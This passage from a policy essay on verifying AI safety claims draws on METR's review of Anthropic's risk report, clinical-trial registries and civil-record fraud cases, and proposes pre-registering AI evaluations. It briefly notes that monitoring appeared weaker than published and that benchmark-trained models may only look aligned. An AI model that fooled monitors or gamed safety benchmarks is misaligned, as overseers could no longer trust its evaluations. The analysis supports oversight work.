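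In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

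The reasons for the "low" rating matter as much as the rating itself. If a model is safe because it was trained well, a more capable successor trained the same way might be safe too. But the argument for safety gets weaker with each release if it rests only on the model's inability to do enough damage. Anthropic has released two more Mythos models since the report's July cutoff, and a reader who applied the "low" rating to them without considering the reason for it could badly misjudge them.

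The public version of the report also left out examples of how Anthropic's monitoring had worked in practice. After seeing these, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest case so far in which a developer's published safety evidence gave a rosier picture than its unpublished evidence. Anthropic may have cut the examples for security, since details of monitoring failures could help somebody evade the system, but the effect on readers is the same. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions during the company's review.

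METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research separately, with much more access, including a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low for the models Anthropic had on July 15, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report, so readers can't directly compare the two findings.

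A dispute about an early warning matters even when the current risk is still low. The threshold is supposed to alert a company before the danger becomes serious, so a developer that recognizes late that a model has crossed it loses some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

The public can't settle this disagreement because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and it was free to state its overall conclusions about risk. Even full publication might not have produced agreement, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

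Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this uncertainty affects the whole idea of verification. Companies don't yet make standardized claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure the risk. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark. A verifier could re-run the benchmark, get the same score and still not know which had happened.

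## What clinical trial registries did about selective reporting

Medicine has been trying to stop selective reporting for more than 20 years, and researchers have measured how well this has worked. Drug companies, like AI developers, test their own products, and they can mislead doctors by publishing only the trials that went well. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that in 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing trial results that showed its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Soon afterwards, critics accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that a group of painkillers, including Vioxx, raised the risk of heart disease.

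### Registration, posting and reanalysis

People often run together three safeguards that work quite differently:

- **Pre-registration:** before a trial starts, its sponsor (the organization responsible for it) records on a public website what it will measure. The record names a primary outcome, the main measure by which people should judge the treatment.
- **Results posting:** after the trial, the sponsor must put a summary of the results on the website, whatever they show.
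- **Reanalysis by a regulator:** the sponsor hands over the raw data on patients, and the regulator's own statisticians analyze it.

For Anthropic's virology score, pre-registration would mean recording the test, the model snapshot and the threshold before running anything. Results posting would require Anthropic to publish the score even if it was embarrassing. For reanalysis, an outsider would recalculate the 0.58 from the transcripts.

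Only reanalysis resembles re-certification. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reanalyzes the trial data for every new drug, and the drug stays off the market until the agency has finished. The FDA doesn't repeat the trial on new patients, so in the terms used for AI, this is a very thorough record check and not a re-run. Pre-registration and results posting require no wait, because nobody has to approve the sponsor's findings before they count.

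The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, came out of a 1997 law covering trials for serious or life-threatening diseases. Medical journals gave it much more force in 2005, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration before the start of a trial a condition of publication (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016, *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*). The editors had no legal power, but researchers and drug companies badly wanted to publish in their journals.

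Congress followed with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which requires sponsors of the trials it covers to post results within a year of the trial's primary completion date. According to the National Law Review, this applies to good and bad results alike, whether or not the product reaches the market. The government did not issue the detailed regulations until 2016. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker run by the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, the law effectively came into force only for trials with results due after January 2018.

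### What the FDA knew and the journals left out

The best measurement of selective reporting in medicine was possible only because the FDA had its own records. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application and state its methods in advance, so the reviews gave a nearly complete list of trials. They then searched for a journal article on each trial, wrote to the manufacturers about any they couldn't find, and compared each article's main result with the FDA's judgment of the trial.

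| FDA's judgment of the trial | Number of trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The FDA considered only 51% of the full set of trials successful. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA, the drug had failed on the outcome the company had named in advance. Nine of those articles left that outcome out, and two put a more favorable one ahead of it.

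The drugs did outperform placebo, but by less than the published articles suggested. Across all the trials, patients on the drugs improved by 0.31 standard deviations more than patients on placebo. In the published articles, the difference was 0.41, about a third larger. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them, but the effect on readers is the same either way.

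The FDA had known about the failed trials all along. It used verified results to decide which drugs to approve, while doctors relied on articles that nobody had compared with those results. For eight of the 12 drugs, Turner's team had to get the FDA's reviews from colleagues who had used freedom of information requests. A government body that checked an AI developer's results in private could leave the public just as badly informed, even if its checks were excellent.

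Reporting has since improved. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones, up from roughly one in ten of the older negative trials. They overstated the drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 in the earlier comparison.

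Registration may explain some of the improvement. Five of the eight failures were unpublished trials of one drug, vilazodone, and the paper lists no registry number for any of the five. But one company's habits could explain that just as well, and the newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones.

### Positive results before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.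 They chose large trials because nearly all of those get published, so unpublished trials can't explain much of the difference.

Registration probably worked by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes. At the usual standard of significance, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of favoring the drug by luck, so the chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). Researchers who were free to make that outcome their main one could often report a success. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. Without registration, almost half of these trials could perhaps have claimed a positive result.

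Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care also improved around 2000, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit, and the NHLBI became much more involved in designing and running the trials. Every later trial was registered and no earlier trial was, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around the same time.

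Another weakness is that the study counts a trial as registered if its entry appeared before the results were published, which could be years after the trial began. The paper lists 12 of the 25 later trials as first funded before 1997, when Congress created the registry. Their entries can't have fixed the primary outcome before the trial started, although an unpublished plan may have done so.

Comparing trials from the same period avoids some of these problems. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* examined 425 trials whose main results could be classed as favorable or not. Results were favorable in 31 of the 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of the 390 registered ones (64%). That gap is much smaller than the one in the heart trials, and registration may not explain all of it, because researchers who ignore the registration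 rule may be careless in other ways. Registration probably reduces false successes, but it almost certainly didn't cause the heart trials' whole fall from 57% to 8%.

### Comparing the entry with the article

A registry entry can reveal a switched outcome only if somebody compares it with the published article. The journals that required registration could have made this comparison before publication, and a team at Oxford checked whether they did.

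For the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, took every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, 67 in all. For each one, they found the outcomes that the researchers had named in advance and looked for them in the article. They didn't object to changes as such. Under the reporting guidelines that all five journals endorsed, researchers may change their outcomes if they say so. (The COMPare team added two measures to its own study at the end, and said so.)

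Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke the guidelines. The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and only 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that weren't declared as new, more than five per trial. The 87% overstates the problem, since it includes trials that only dropped or added a minor outcome. More worryingly, 13 of the trials, about one in five, left out at least one primary outcome entirely.

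The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* printed 16 of its 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs. The *New England Journal* said it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report, and editors at another journal suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. These journals had publicly committed to the rule, but some of their editors apparently didn't understand it.

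The comparison took between one and seven hours per trial, or between 67 and 469 hours for all 67. The team knows of only two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it reported. The work needed no confidential data, because the registry entries, protocols and articles were already available. Checking whether the underlying measurements were right would have required far more time and access.

### Missing results and unused fines

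Results posting has a similar history of a good rule with little enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, concluded that compliance with the 2007 law was "poor, and not improving", probably because regulators weren't enforcing it. They downloaded the registry's data every month from March 2018 to September 2019 (HealthExec, *More than half of clinical studies fail to post results*). Sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of the trials (Cardiac Interventions Today, *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail*, 2020), and either on time or late for 64% (InSight+, *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*).

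Universities, hospitals and governments broke the rule far more often than companies did, and the US government's own trials were the least likely to have results on time. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found similar neglect among 1,091 trials completed at seven universities between 2014 and 2017. Only 64% were registered before they started, and only 46% had summary results on a registry. Many results go missing because nobody at the institution is responsible for posting them, so a missing result is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that someone is hiding bad news.

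The newest figures are somewhat better but hard to compare. In 2026, the FDA estimated that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. On March 30, it sent more than 2,200 companies and researchers reminders about more than 3,000 trials. King & Spalding notes in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the agency didn't say which years it had examined. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for the publication of trial results, cites an independent tracking tool that put the missing share at 21.5%. Either figure would be an improvement on the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found, although sponsors of the older trials have also had more years to post late.

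TranspariMED blames part of the problem on how Congress wrote the law. The FDA has to review the files on each trial to decide whether the law covers it, which makes large-scale enforcement slow. For its 2026 reminders, the agency seems to have stopped trying to identify the covered trials precisely and instead wrote to everyone who appeared to owe results. An AI registry could avoid this with a simple rule, such as covering every evaluation that a company mentions in its safety framework.

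The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, if it still hasn't complied 30 days after a formal notice, so a further year's delay could cost more than $3.6 million. But the agency has hardly used this power. pharmaphorum's *FDA renews criticism of trial sponsors over transparency* counted more than 230 preliminary warnings and found no record of a fine. By the summer of 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list showed eight formal notices since 2021. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

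The FDA sent ten letters in more than five years, while more than 3,000 trials appeared to be overdue in a single month, so the letters are not much of a deterrent. But they do seem to work on the people who get them. UAEM, a campaign group that promotes access to medicines, found that the early notices were "highly successful in yielding compliance", and six of the eight entries on the FDA's list have a response letter. Sending more letters may have helped much more than imposing bigger fines.

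Sponsors also do better when a regulator has asked for a particular study. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news report, describes research on the follow-up studies that the FDA attaches to some approvals. Companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs, and had published most of the results. In these cases, the FDA knows which study it is waiting for and which company has to deliver it.

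Goldacre, one of the founders of COMPare, argued in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015) that registration would need audits and individual accountability to work, and the evidence since then supports him. A registry makes missing and altered results easy to find without delaying any trials. But finding them doesn't help if journals reject the corrections and regulators don't follow up.

### A registry entry for one AI safety test

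Several groups have proposed pre-registration for AI evaluations. Carro, Burnell and colleagues make the most detailed proposal in *PREP-Eval*. They complain that developers' system cards say little about why the developers chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others that they didn't report. The protocol has six phases. At the end of the third, before collecting any data, the evaluator files a plan in a time-stamped repository. The plan can be public or visible only to a trusted reviewer. Evaluators can depart from it if they record the change and explain it in a final report.

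Other proposals are less specific. Carro and colleagues report that RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) recommends pre-registration, and that the UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it already used the practice. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, written in consultation with 23 experts, sets a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests. That standard would help in deciding what fields a registry needs.

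Almost nobody pre-registers AI evaluations yet. Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch for a tool that would lock in such plans, cites a project called Evaluation Cards, which included a field for pre-registration. Of 635 benchmarks, 0.0% had anything in that field. A low figure obviously helps the pitch, but it fits how little pre-registration appears in system cards.

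An entry for one test could be short. This one is invented, for a company that wants to know whether its model gives dangerous help with virology:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The last snapshot before release, tested once with its safeguards and once without; fingerprint of each set of weights |
| Test | Virology test, version 3; fingerprint of the question file |
| Effort allowed | Ten full runs, with web search and at least one million tokens per question; further attempts allowed if reported separately |
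| Scoring | Average of all ten runs; refusals count as wrong answers, and the report gives their number |
| Threshold | If the version without safeguards averages 50 or more, the company treats the model as dangerous and adds protections before release |
| Dates | Registered March 1; testing from March 8 to March 12; results due March 19, whatever they show |
| Changes | None so far; each change needs a date and a reason |

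The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different string, and nobody can work out the file from the string. A company can therefore publish the fingerprint in March and show the file in June to a verifier, who can confirm that it is the same file.

The entry should cover the model both before and after safeguards are added, because refusals can hide a dangerous ability. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that leading companies rarely tested both versions.

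The scoring line does the most to prevent selective reporting. In the earlier example, a model whose true average was 2 points over the danger threshold had an 82% chance of appearing to fall below it if the company published only the lowest of ten scores. If the company has to publish the average of the ten runs, that chance drops to less than one in a thousand, because the average has a standard deviation of 2/√10, or about 0.63 points, compared with 2 points for a single run.

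An outsider could check the finished report against this entry in minutes, and software could do most of the checking. The check would show whether the company had tested the promised version, changed its threshold or missed its deadline, but it wouldn't expose invented logs or improve a weak test.

### Where AI testing differs from a drug trial

A company can't easily run a drug trial in secret, look at the result and register it afterwards, because a trial takes years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients. An AI company can do this with a safety test in an afternoon on its own computers. Carro and colleagues hope that public registration will discourage this, because outsiders may comment on the plan and ask for changes that the company couldn't make if it had already run the test. That would help with a few important tests but would do little for hundreds of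 routine ones. For those, a verifier would need access to the company's computing logs to confirm that there were no earlier runs, which would cost as much as other record checks.

Models also change much faster than drugs. A drug stays chemically the same throughout a trial, but a developer may produce a new snapshot every week and choose the final one days before release. Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol doesn't suit very short timelines, or routine evaluations whose methods are already settled. A company could avoid much of this problem by registering a standing plan that sets the test, effort and threshold once for whichever snapshot it releases. It would then add only a fingerprint and a date for each new model.

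Some tests have to stay secret. A company can use a fingerprint to commit to one of these tests without revealing it, but it could cheat by registering ten plans and later revealing only the one that turned out well. To prevent this, the registry would have to show how many plans each company had filed and require an outcome for every one, even if only a verifier could read the details.

Copying medicine too closely could make AI testing less safe in one respect. Drug researchers who try many analyses tend to make a drug look better than it is, so fixing the analysis in advance makes the result more cautious. In tests for dangerous abilities, extra attempts usually make the model look worse, because trying more prompts and tools may reveal an ability the testers had missed. A plan that capped their effort would shield the company from unfavorable results. The entry above therefore sets a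 minimum token budget and allows further attempts if the company reports them separately.

Medical journals also helped enforce registration, because a researcher who skipped it risked being unable to publish in *The Lancet*. AI developers publish system cards on their own websites and don't need an editor's permission. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should play a role similar to the journals'. A conference can set conditions for the papers it accepts, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model with a system card that no conference has reviewed.

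Lawmakers have more leverage, and the FRONTIER Act's duty to publish catastrophic-risk assessments is already a form of results posting. But unless a developer specifies in its safety framework which version it will test, how much effort it will put into testing and what score would change its plans, it can still decide these things after seeing the results. Requiring those few lines in advance would add very little to the cost of a release and would give the bill's auditors specific commitments to compare with the report.

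## What happened when governments reissued or rechecked civil records

In the Philippines, many institutions accept a birth certificate only after a national agency has reissued it under the agency's name. The national copy is much harder to forge than a local one, but the agency also copies any false entries in the original record.

### From the local register to the national copy

In the Philippines, a parent, hospital or midwife registers a birth at the civil registry of the town or city where it happened. The local office sends the record to the Philippine Statistics Authority (PSA), which keeps a national database and prints certified copies on security paper. A certified copy is required to get a passport. PSAHelpline's *A Guide to Understanding Birth Registrations and Birth Certificates* (2022) also lists it as a requirement for preschool, licensing exams and bank accounts.

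PSAHelpline puts the usual wait for the copy at two to four months, or about three weeks if the parents take the papers to the PSA themselves. The Philippine Embassy in Washington, D.C.'s *Philippine Statistics Authority (PSA) Certificates* lists a six-month wait for births that parents report to that embassy. Some people wait and still get no copy, because the local office never forwarded the record or lost it in a fire or flood. They then have to ask that office to send or reconstruct it.

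People who can't wait can ask for "authentication" of the local document. They bring a copy certified by the local office, and staff at the Philippine Statistics Authority (PSA) look for the record in the national database. If it isn't there yet, they compare the local official's signature with a specimen on file. A PSA service guide from the pandemic years allows about two hours for this and sets a fee of 155 pesos. According to the guide, authentication "only confirms" that an authorized official issued the document and that the signature resembles the specimen. The equivalent for AI safety test results would be a check of who issued them.

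The full PSA copy looks more impressive but adds hardly any evidence about the birth. Edge Davao's *PSA 11 to help probe fraudulent birth registrations in Davao Sur* (2024) explains that the PSA issues copies from whatever records the local offices submit. The PSA doesn't directly supervise those offices, which belong to local governments, and it can only recommend that they discipline their staff. Most of the months of waiting are presumably spent forwarding and processing records, not investigating them.

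The system does stop forgeries. Bordey's *Senators see 'syndicate' in use of fake birth certificates* describes a certificate used to apply for a passport. Its security paper came from a PSA outlet in Cotabato City and its barcode from one in Tuguegarao, and its contents didn't match the database. Another certificate, supposedly from Pasig City, appeared in neither the national database nor the city's register. When 2,000 blank sheets of security paper went missing from a PSA office, the agency told other government bodies to refuse anything printed on them.

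### Authentic certificates with false contents

In July 2024, a 21-year-old Chinese national applied for a Philippine passport in Davao City with a birth certificate, a driver's license and a national identity card. Passport staff became suspicious because he spoke neither Cebuano nor Tagalog (Colina, 2024, *Chinese national arrested in Davao for falsifying documents*). The National Bureau of Investigation (NBI) concluded that the documents were "original" copies containing false information. The man's family had registered his birth in 2013, years late, in the nearby town of Santa Cruz. He told investigators that a doctor had delivered him, but the certificate named a traditional healer (Inquirer, *NBI Davao uncovers ‘200 falsified birth certificates’ issued to Chinese*).

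The NBI said he had used the birth certificate to get his other documents. An official who saw three matching documents might have felt more confident, but all three depended on the same false entry.

The NBI started with nearly 200 such certificates from 2018 and 2019, and investigators found many more as they went through other years. Within about a week of the arrest, the NBI said there were up to 1,200 since 2016. Edge Davao's *NBI Davao uncovers 1,200 spurious birth certificates registered in Sta. Cruz* reports that, as in the first case, the certificates were authentic but the information in them was invented. Town officials later told a Senate committee that there were 1,501 from 2016 to 2023. The NBI then raised the figure to at least 1,576 and filed 66 counts against the former registrar and three other employees, according to Villeza, in *Davao civil registrar faces raps over fake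 birth certificates*.

These figures count suspicious registrations, and nobody has proved that all of them are false. The town picked out late registrations with foreign-sounding names and found that supporting papers were missing, according to GMA News' *Davao del Sur town issued 1,501 birth certificates to foreigners*. Its legal officer said he couldn't yet conclude that the entries themselves were false. A Filipino of Chinese descent whose parents registered the birth late and lost some papers could fit the same description. The NBI had also said that some of the 1,200 registrations in its earlier count were legal.

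Other evidence suggests that most were probably false. In 54 cases, the certificate didn't name a Filipino parent, although Philippine citizenship passes by descent. ABS-CBN's *1,501 irregular birth certificates issued to foreigners from Davao Del Sur* reports that the NBI checked 102 of the 1,501 people and found that none lived at the address on their certificate. If the NBI had chosen those 102 at random, a statistical rule of thumb would put the share of all 1,501 living at their stated address at no more than about 3%. But investigators usually start with the most suspicious cases, so the rest may differ, and a wrong address doesn't prove a certificate false, because honest people also move house. The mayor also said that one midwife had apparently signed for births in many villages and didn't seem to exist. He had heard that foreigners paid 100,000 pesos each for a birth certificate,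 a license and a passport.

### Whether the PSA reissued the false records

The PSA almost certainly issued copies of at least some of the Santa Cruz records, and people used them, but there is no published count.

The records had clearly reached the national database. In its statement on the first 200 cases, the Philippine Statistics Authority (PSA) said the records came from the Santa Cruz office and that it was blocking doubtful ones in its own system. PSA head Dennis Mapa later told senators that the agency had asked government lawyers to cancel 1,472 birth certificates, most from Santa Cruz. It had blocked them all "to prevent their release", according to Market Monitor's *PSA flags irregular late birth registrations, blocks over 1,400 civil registry documents*. Before the block, anyone entitled to a copy could presumably have ordered one.

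Passport applications provide similar evidence. Applicants need a PSA copy, and Bordey reports that the Department of Foreign Affairs named Santa Cruz as one of the four main sources of the spurious documents it had received. Some of those documents may have been forgeries, like the one from Pasig. Cabayan reports in *Chinese nabbed after presenting Philippine passport* that immigration officers at the airport near Boracay stopped a Chinese national who had a Philippine passport and a birth certificate giving Santa Cruz as his birthplace. The article doesn't establish whether the passport was genuine or whether the PSA had issued the certificate. If both are true, a false local entry had passed through two national agencies.

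Such failures occurred in more than one town. In 2023, the Department of Foreign Affairs said that foreigners were getting passports with "authentic and genuine" PSA certificates. The PSA checked the certificates of seven foreigners who had received passports and called six of them fake because the data from the local registry were fake (GMA News' *PSA found 308 fake birth certificates used for PH passport application* (2023)). The two agencies were apparently describing the same kind of document, and both were right, since the department meant that the paper was genuine and the PSA meant that the facts recorded on it were false. The seventh record was authentic and true, but it belonged to a Filipina whose identity the foreigner had taken.

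The passport office could ask the PSA about any document, and sent it more than 26,000 validation requests between January and September 2023. The PSA found 308 fake birth certificates. But Bordey quotes the department as saying that it can check the security paper but not whether the contents are true. Staff therefore made up their own tests. Some suspected impostors spoke Filipino and had memorized their certificates, so staff asked them about show business, including the love life of the film star Nora Aunor (Inquirer's *DFA poses Filipino showbiz questions to foil ‘impostors’*). These questions were a small independent test that could catch someone whose papers were perfect, but could also fail a Filipino who never watches films.

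By the hearings on its 2025 budget, the department had rejected 171 applicants of "questionable" nationality and canceled 66 passports issued to foreigners, according to GMA News' *DFA rejects 171 passport applications from 'questionable nationalities'*. These are national figures, so they don't show how many of the applicants had Santa Cruz certificates.

### Correcting the register

False entries can affect records made after the original fraud. Senator Pia Cayetano, who led the Senate inquiry, described parents with fake certificates who later had a baby. The registrar would use the parents' certificates to record the birth on time, so the baby's record would lack the warning sign of late registration.

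The PSA can block a record quickly, but canceling one takes a legal petition. By November 2024, it had blocked the birth certificates of 1,627 foreigners but had sent only 18 cases to government lawyers for cancellation, according to *1,627 birth certificates of foreigners blocked* (2024). The agency was also auditing about 50,000 late registrations. Market Monitor reports that the agency eventually judged 840 of them, or about 1.7%, "highly irregular". If the PSA had blocked every registration it was auditing, it would have blocked the records of almost 60 other people for each highly irregular case.

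Late registration also exists for good reasons. The PSA's database lacked birth records for 1.2 million Filipinos, and a committee of legislators put the national total without records at 3.7 million. Many live in remote areas and would need to register late. The PSA now requires late registrants to give biometric data and enroll in the national identity system when they register. This should make it harder for one person to use several identities, but the data can't establish where somebody was born.

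The NBI is still looking for false registrations. In October 2026, its director ordered a nationwide investigation and gave regional offices 90 days to produce a first inventory (Damicog, 2026, *NBI launches nationwide probe into fraudulently acquired citizenship documents*). In December, Macababbad (2026), in *NBI intensifies efforts vs issuance of fake birth certificates*, reported that the bureau was stepping up operations, especially in Santa Cruz.

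### Puerto Rico's replacement certificates

Puerto Rico had accurate records but lost control of the copies. Schools, employers and other institutions used to ask for an original birth certificate and keep it, so hundreds of thousands sat in poorly protected files. Thieves stole many of them and sold them for up to $10,000 each. The *Puerto Rico Birth Certificates Law 191 of 2009 Fact Sheet* says that about 40% of the passport fraud cases recently investigated by the US State Department's security service involved birth certificates of people born in Puerto Rico.

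In December 2009, Puerto Rico passed a law canceling every birth certificate issued before July 1, 2010. People born on the island had to order a new copy with stronger security features, usually for $5. The law also banned institutions in Puerto Rico from keeping original certificates, a practice that had led to thefts.

Under the original timetable, the old certificates would have expired on June 30 and the first new ones would have appeared on July 1, so at the changeover almost nobody born in Puerto Rico would have had a valid certificate. The government first moved the expiry date to September 30. It hired 47 temporary workers, extended office hours and asked people who didn't need a certificate immediately to wait (National Guard's *Puerto Rico extends validity of current birth certificates* (2010)). It then moved the expiry date again, to October 30, so old and new certificates were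 both valid for four months.

After that, neither thieves nor rightful owners could use the old certificates. The Social Security Administration's *Acceptance of Puerto Rico Birth Certificates* (2025) tells staff not to process an application for a Social Security number if the applicant presents an older certificate. The applicant must get a new one first. Staff who handle benefit claims can sometimes use other evidence of age, such as a religious record made before the person turned five.

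Voiding the old copies made the stolen ones useless for such purposes, even though nobody knew which ones thieves had taken. It couldn't undo what criminals had already done with them. People who applied for a new certificate by mail had to include a copy of a government photo ID, such as a passport or driver's license, and criminals had used stolen certificates to get those documents. An impostor with a license obtained this way could have ordered the more secure certificate too. The 40% figure predates the law, so it can't show how much fraud replacing the certificates prevented.

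### Pakistan's recheck of identity cards

In 2016, Pakistan's National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA) spent six months re-verifying the country's computerized identity cards. It sent 101 million text messages asking heads of families to verify their family members, according to Dawn's *Over 450,000 fake CNICs blocked in three years, says interior minister*. The families identified 86,380 "intruders", apparently strangers whom NADRA had listed as their relatives.

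This check could find false entries that reissuing would have missed, because it drew on knowledge from outside the database. Reprinting a Santa Cruz record would not have shown the PSA that the midwife didn't exist. But relatives aren't always reliable. A family that had sold a place in its records would presumably vouch for the stranger, and one in a feud might disown a real cousin.

The number of blocked cards is less certain. The interior minister, Chaudhry Nisar Ali Khan, said the authorities had blocked around 450,000. Tanoli (2016), in *CNICs re-verification*, attributes them to the campaign in one place but quotes the minister as saying they were blocked over three and a half years. The longer period must be right, since the minister's figure for all of 2016 was 223,512. His yearly figures also add up to only about 348,000, even counting from 2011, and neither report explains the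 difference of about 100,000.

The minister's plans suggest that some of the 450,000 cards were genuine, although Dawn describes them all as fake. He announced an 18-member parliamentary committee to oversee the restoration of wrongly blocked cards, with monthly reports from NADRA. A Senate committee was also worried. Its chairman had received many complaints from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa and the neighboring tribal areas about cards blocked for unknown reasons.

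Neither report gives the number of people who had wrongly lost the use of their cards or how long they waited to regain it. The minister's claim that the identification of the intruders was "almost 100% correct" is hard to take seriously, because he also said that NADRA needed more time to work out how many were foreigners or held fake cards.

Even a very accurate check can harm many people when it covers a whole population. In a hypothetical country, 100 million people hold cards and 100,000 of them are impostors. A check that catches 90% of the impostors and wrongly flags one in a thousand genuine holders would flag 90,000 impostors and 99,900 genuine holders, so more than half of the people flagged would be genuine.

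The burden of proof also fell unevenly. People could get their cards back, at least temporarily, with evidence such as land records, school certificates or a passport from before 1978, or proof that they or a blood relative had a government job. A landless family with little schooling would have struggled to produce any of this, however long it had lived in Pakistan.

### The same problems in AI testing

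| Problem | Civil records | AI testing | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged document | A certificate pieced together from two PSA outlets | A fake system card | Provenance check |
| Genuine record, wrong holder | A stolen Puerto Rican certificate | A real score from a different version of the model | Comparing the tested model with the released one |
| Authentic document, false contents | A Santa Cruz registration | A wrong or invented score in a genuine system card | Record check or re-run |

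Forgery causes much less trouble in AI than in civil registration, because developers publish system cards on their own websites, where readers can check them. A rule that only had a public body reissue those cards would therefore have little forgery to prevent. If the body confirmed that Anthropic's virology score of 0.58 came from Anthropic and then printed it under a government seal, any mistake in the score would remain. The seal might even mislead insurers and hospitals into assuming that somebody had checked the test. A verifier could avoid this by stating on the document exactly what it checked, as the PSA does for authentication.

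The score for Meta's Llama 4 was real but came from an unreleased version, which makes it the closest AI counterpart to a stolen certificate. A verifier can catch this kind of substitution more easily than a passport officer can, by comparing the fingerprints of the tested and released weights. The verifier would still have to check the safeguards and tools around the model separately, since a company can change those without changing the weights.

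A mistaken result can also lead to mistakes about later models, much as the parents' false certificates lead to a false one for their baby. The European code of practice allows a company to skip outside evaluators if its new model resembles one already judged safe enough. If a company does this, any mistake about the first model carries over to the second, and the paperwork may still look in order.

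Pakistan's experience is most relevant to a regulator that wants to recheck old results. Suppose a new law discounted every published score for which the developer couldn't produce full logs. Some developers would fail because they had invented or misreported a score, and others because nobody had told them to keep the logs. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by requiring developers to keep logs well before inspections begin. Unlike a birth, a test can be repeated, so a developer without logs should also get the chance to run it again.

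Civil records are a poor guide to AI safety testing in other respects. Whether a person was born in Santa Cruz is a matter of fact, and a better investigation will get closer to the answer, but two honest testers can get different scores from the same model and both be right.

A civil registrar is supposed to be independent of the family, and the fraud in Santa Cruz apparently needed corrupt or careless officials. An AI developer records the test results of its own product, so it has a conflict of interest from the start. Checking the original entry is therefore more important in AI than in civil registration, and reissuing the entry does not remove that conflict.

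That deeper check is more practical for AI because there are far fewer models to check. NADRA had to rely on text messages because it was checking a whole country, while a verifier of frontier models might face 20 major releases a year and could spend weeks on each. If it wrongly failed 5% of them, it would hold up about one model a year. That could be expensive, but the company would know which test it had failed and could afford experts to contest the finding. Many of the Pakistanis who complained to the Senate didn't know why NADRA had blocked their cards.

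## What testing by government AI institutes has added

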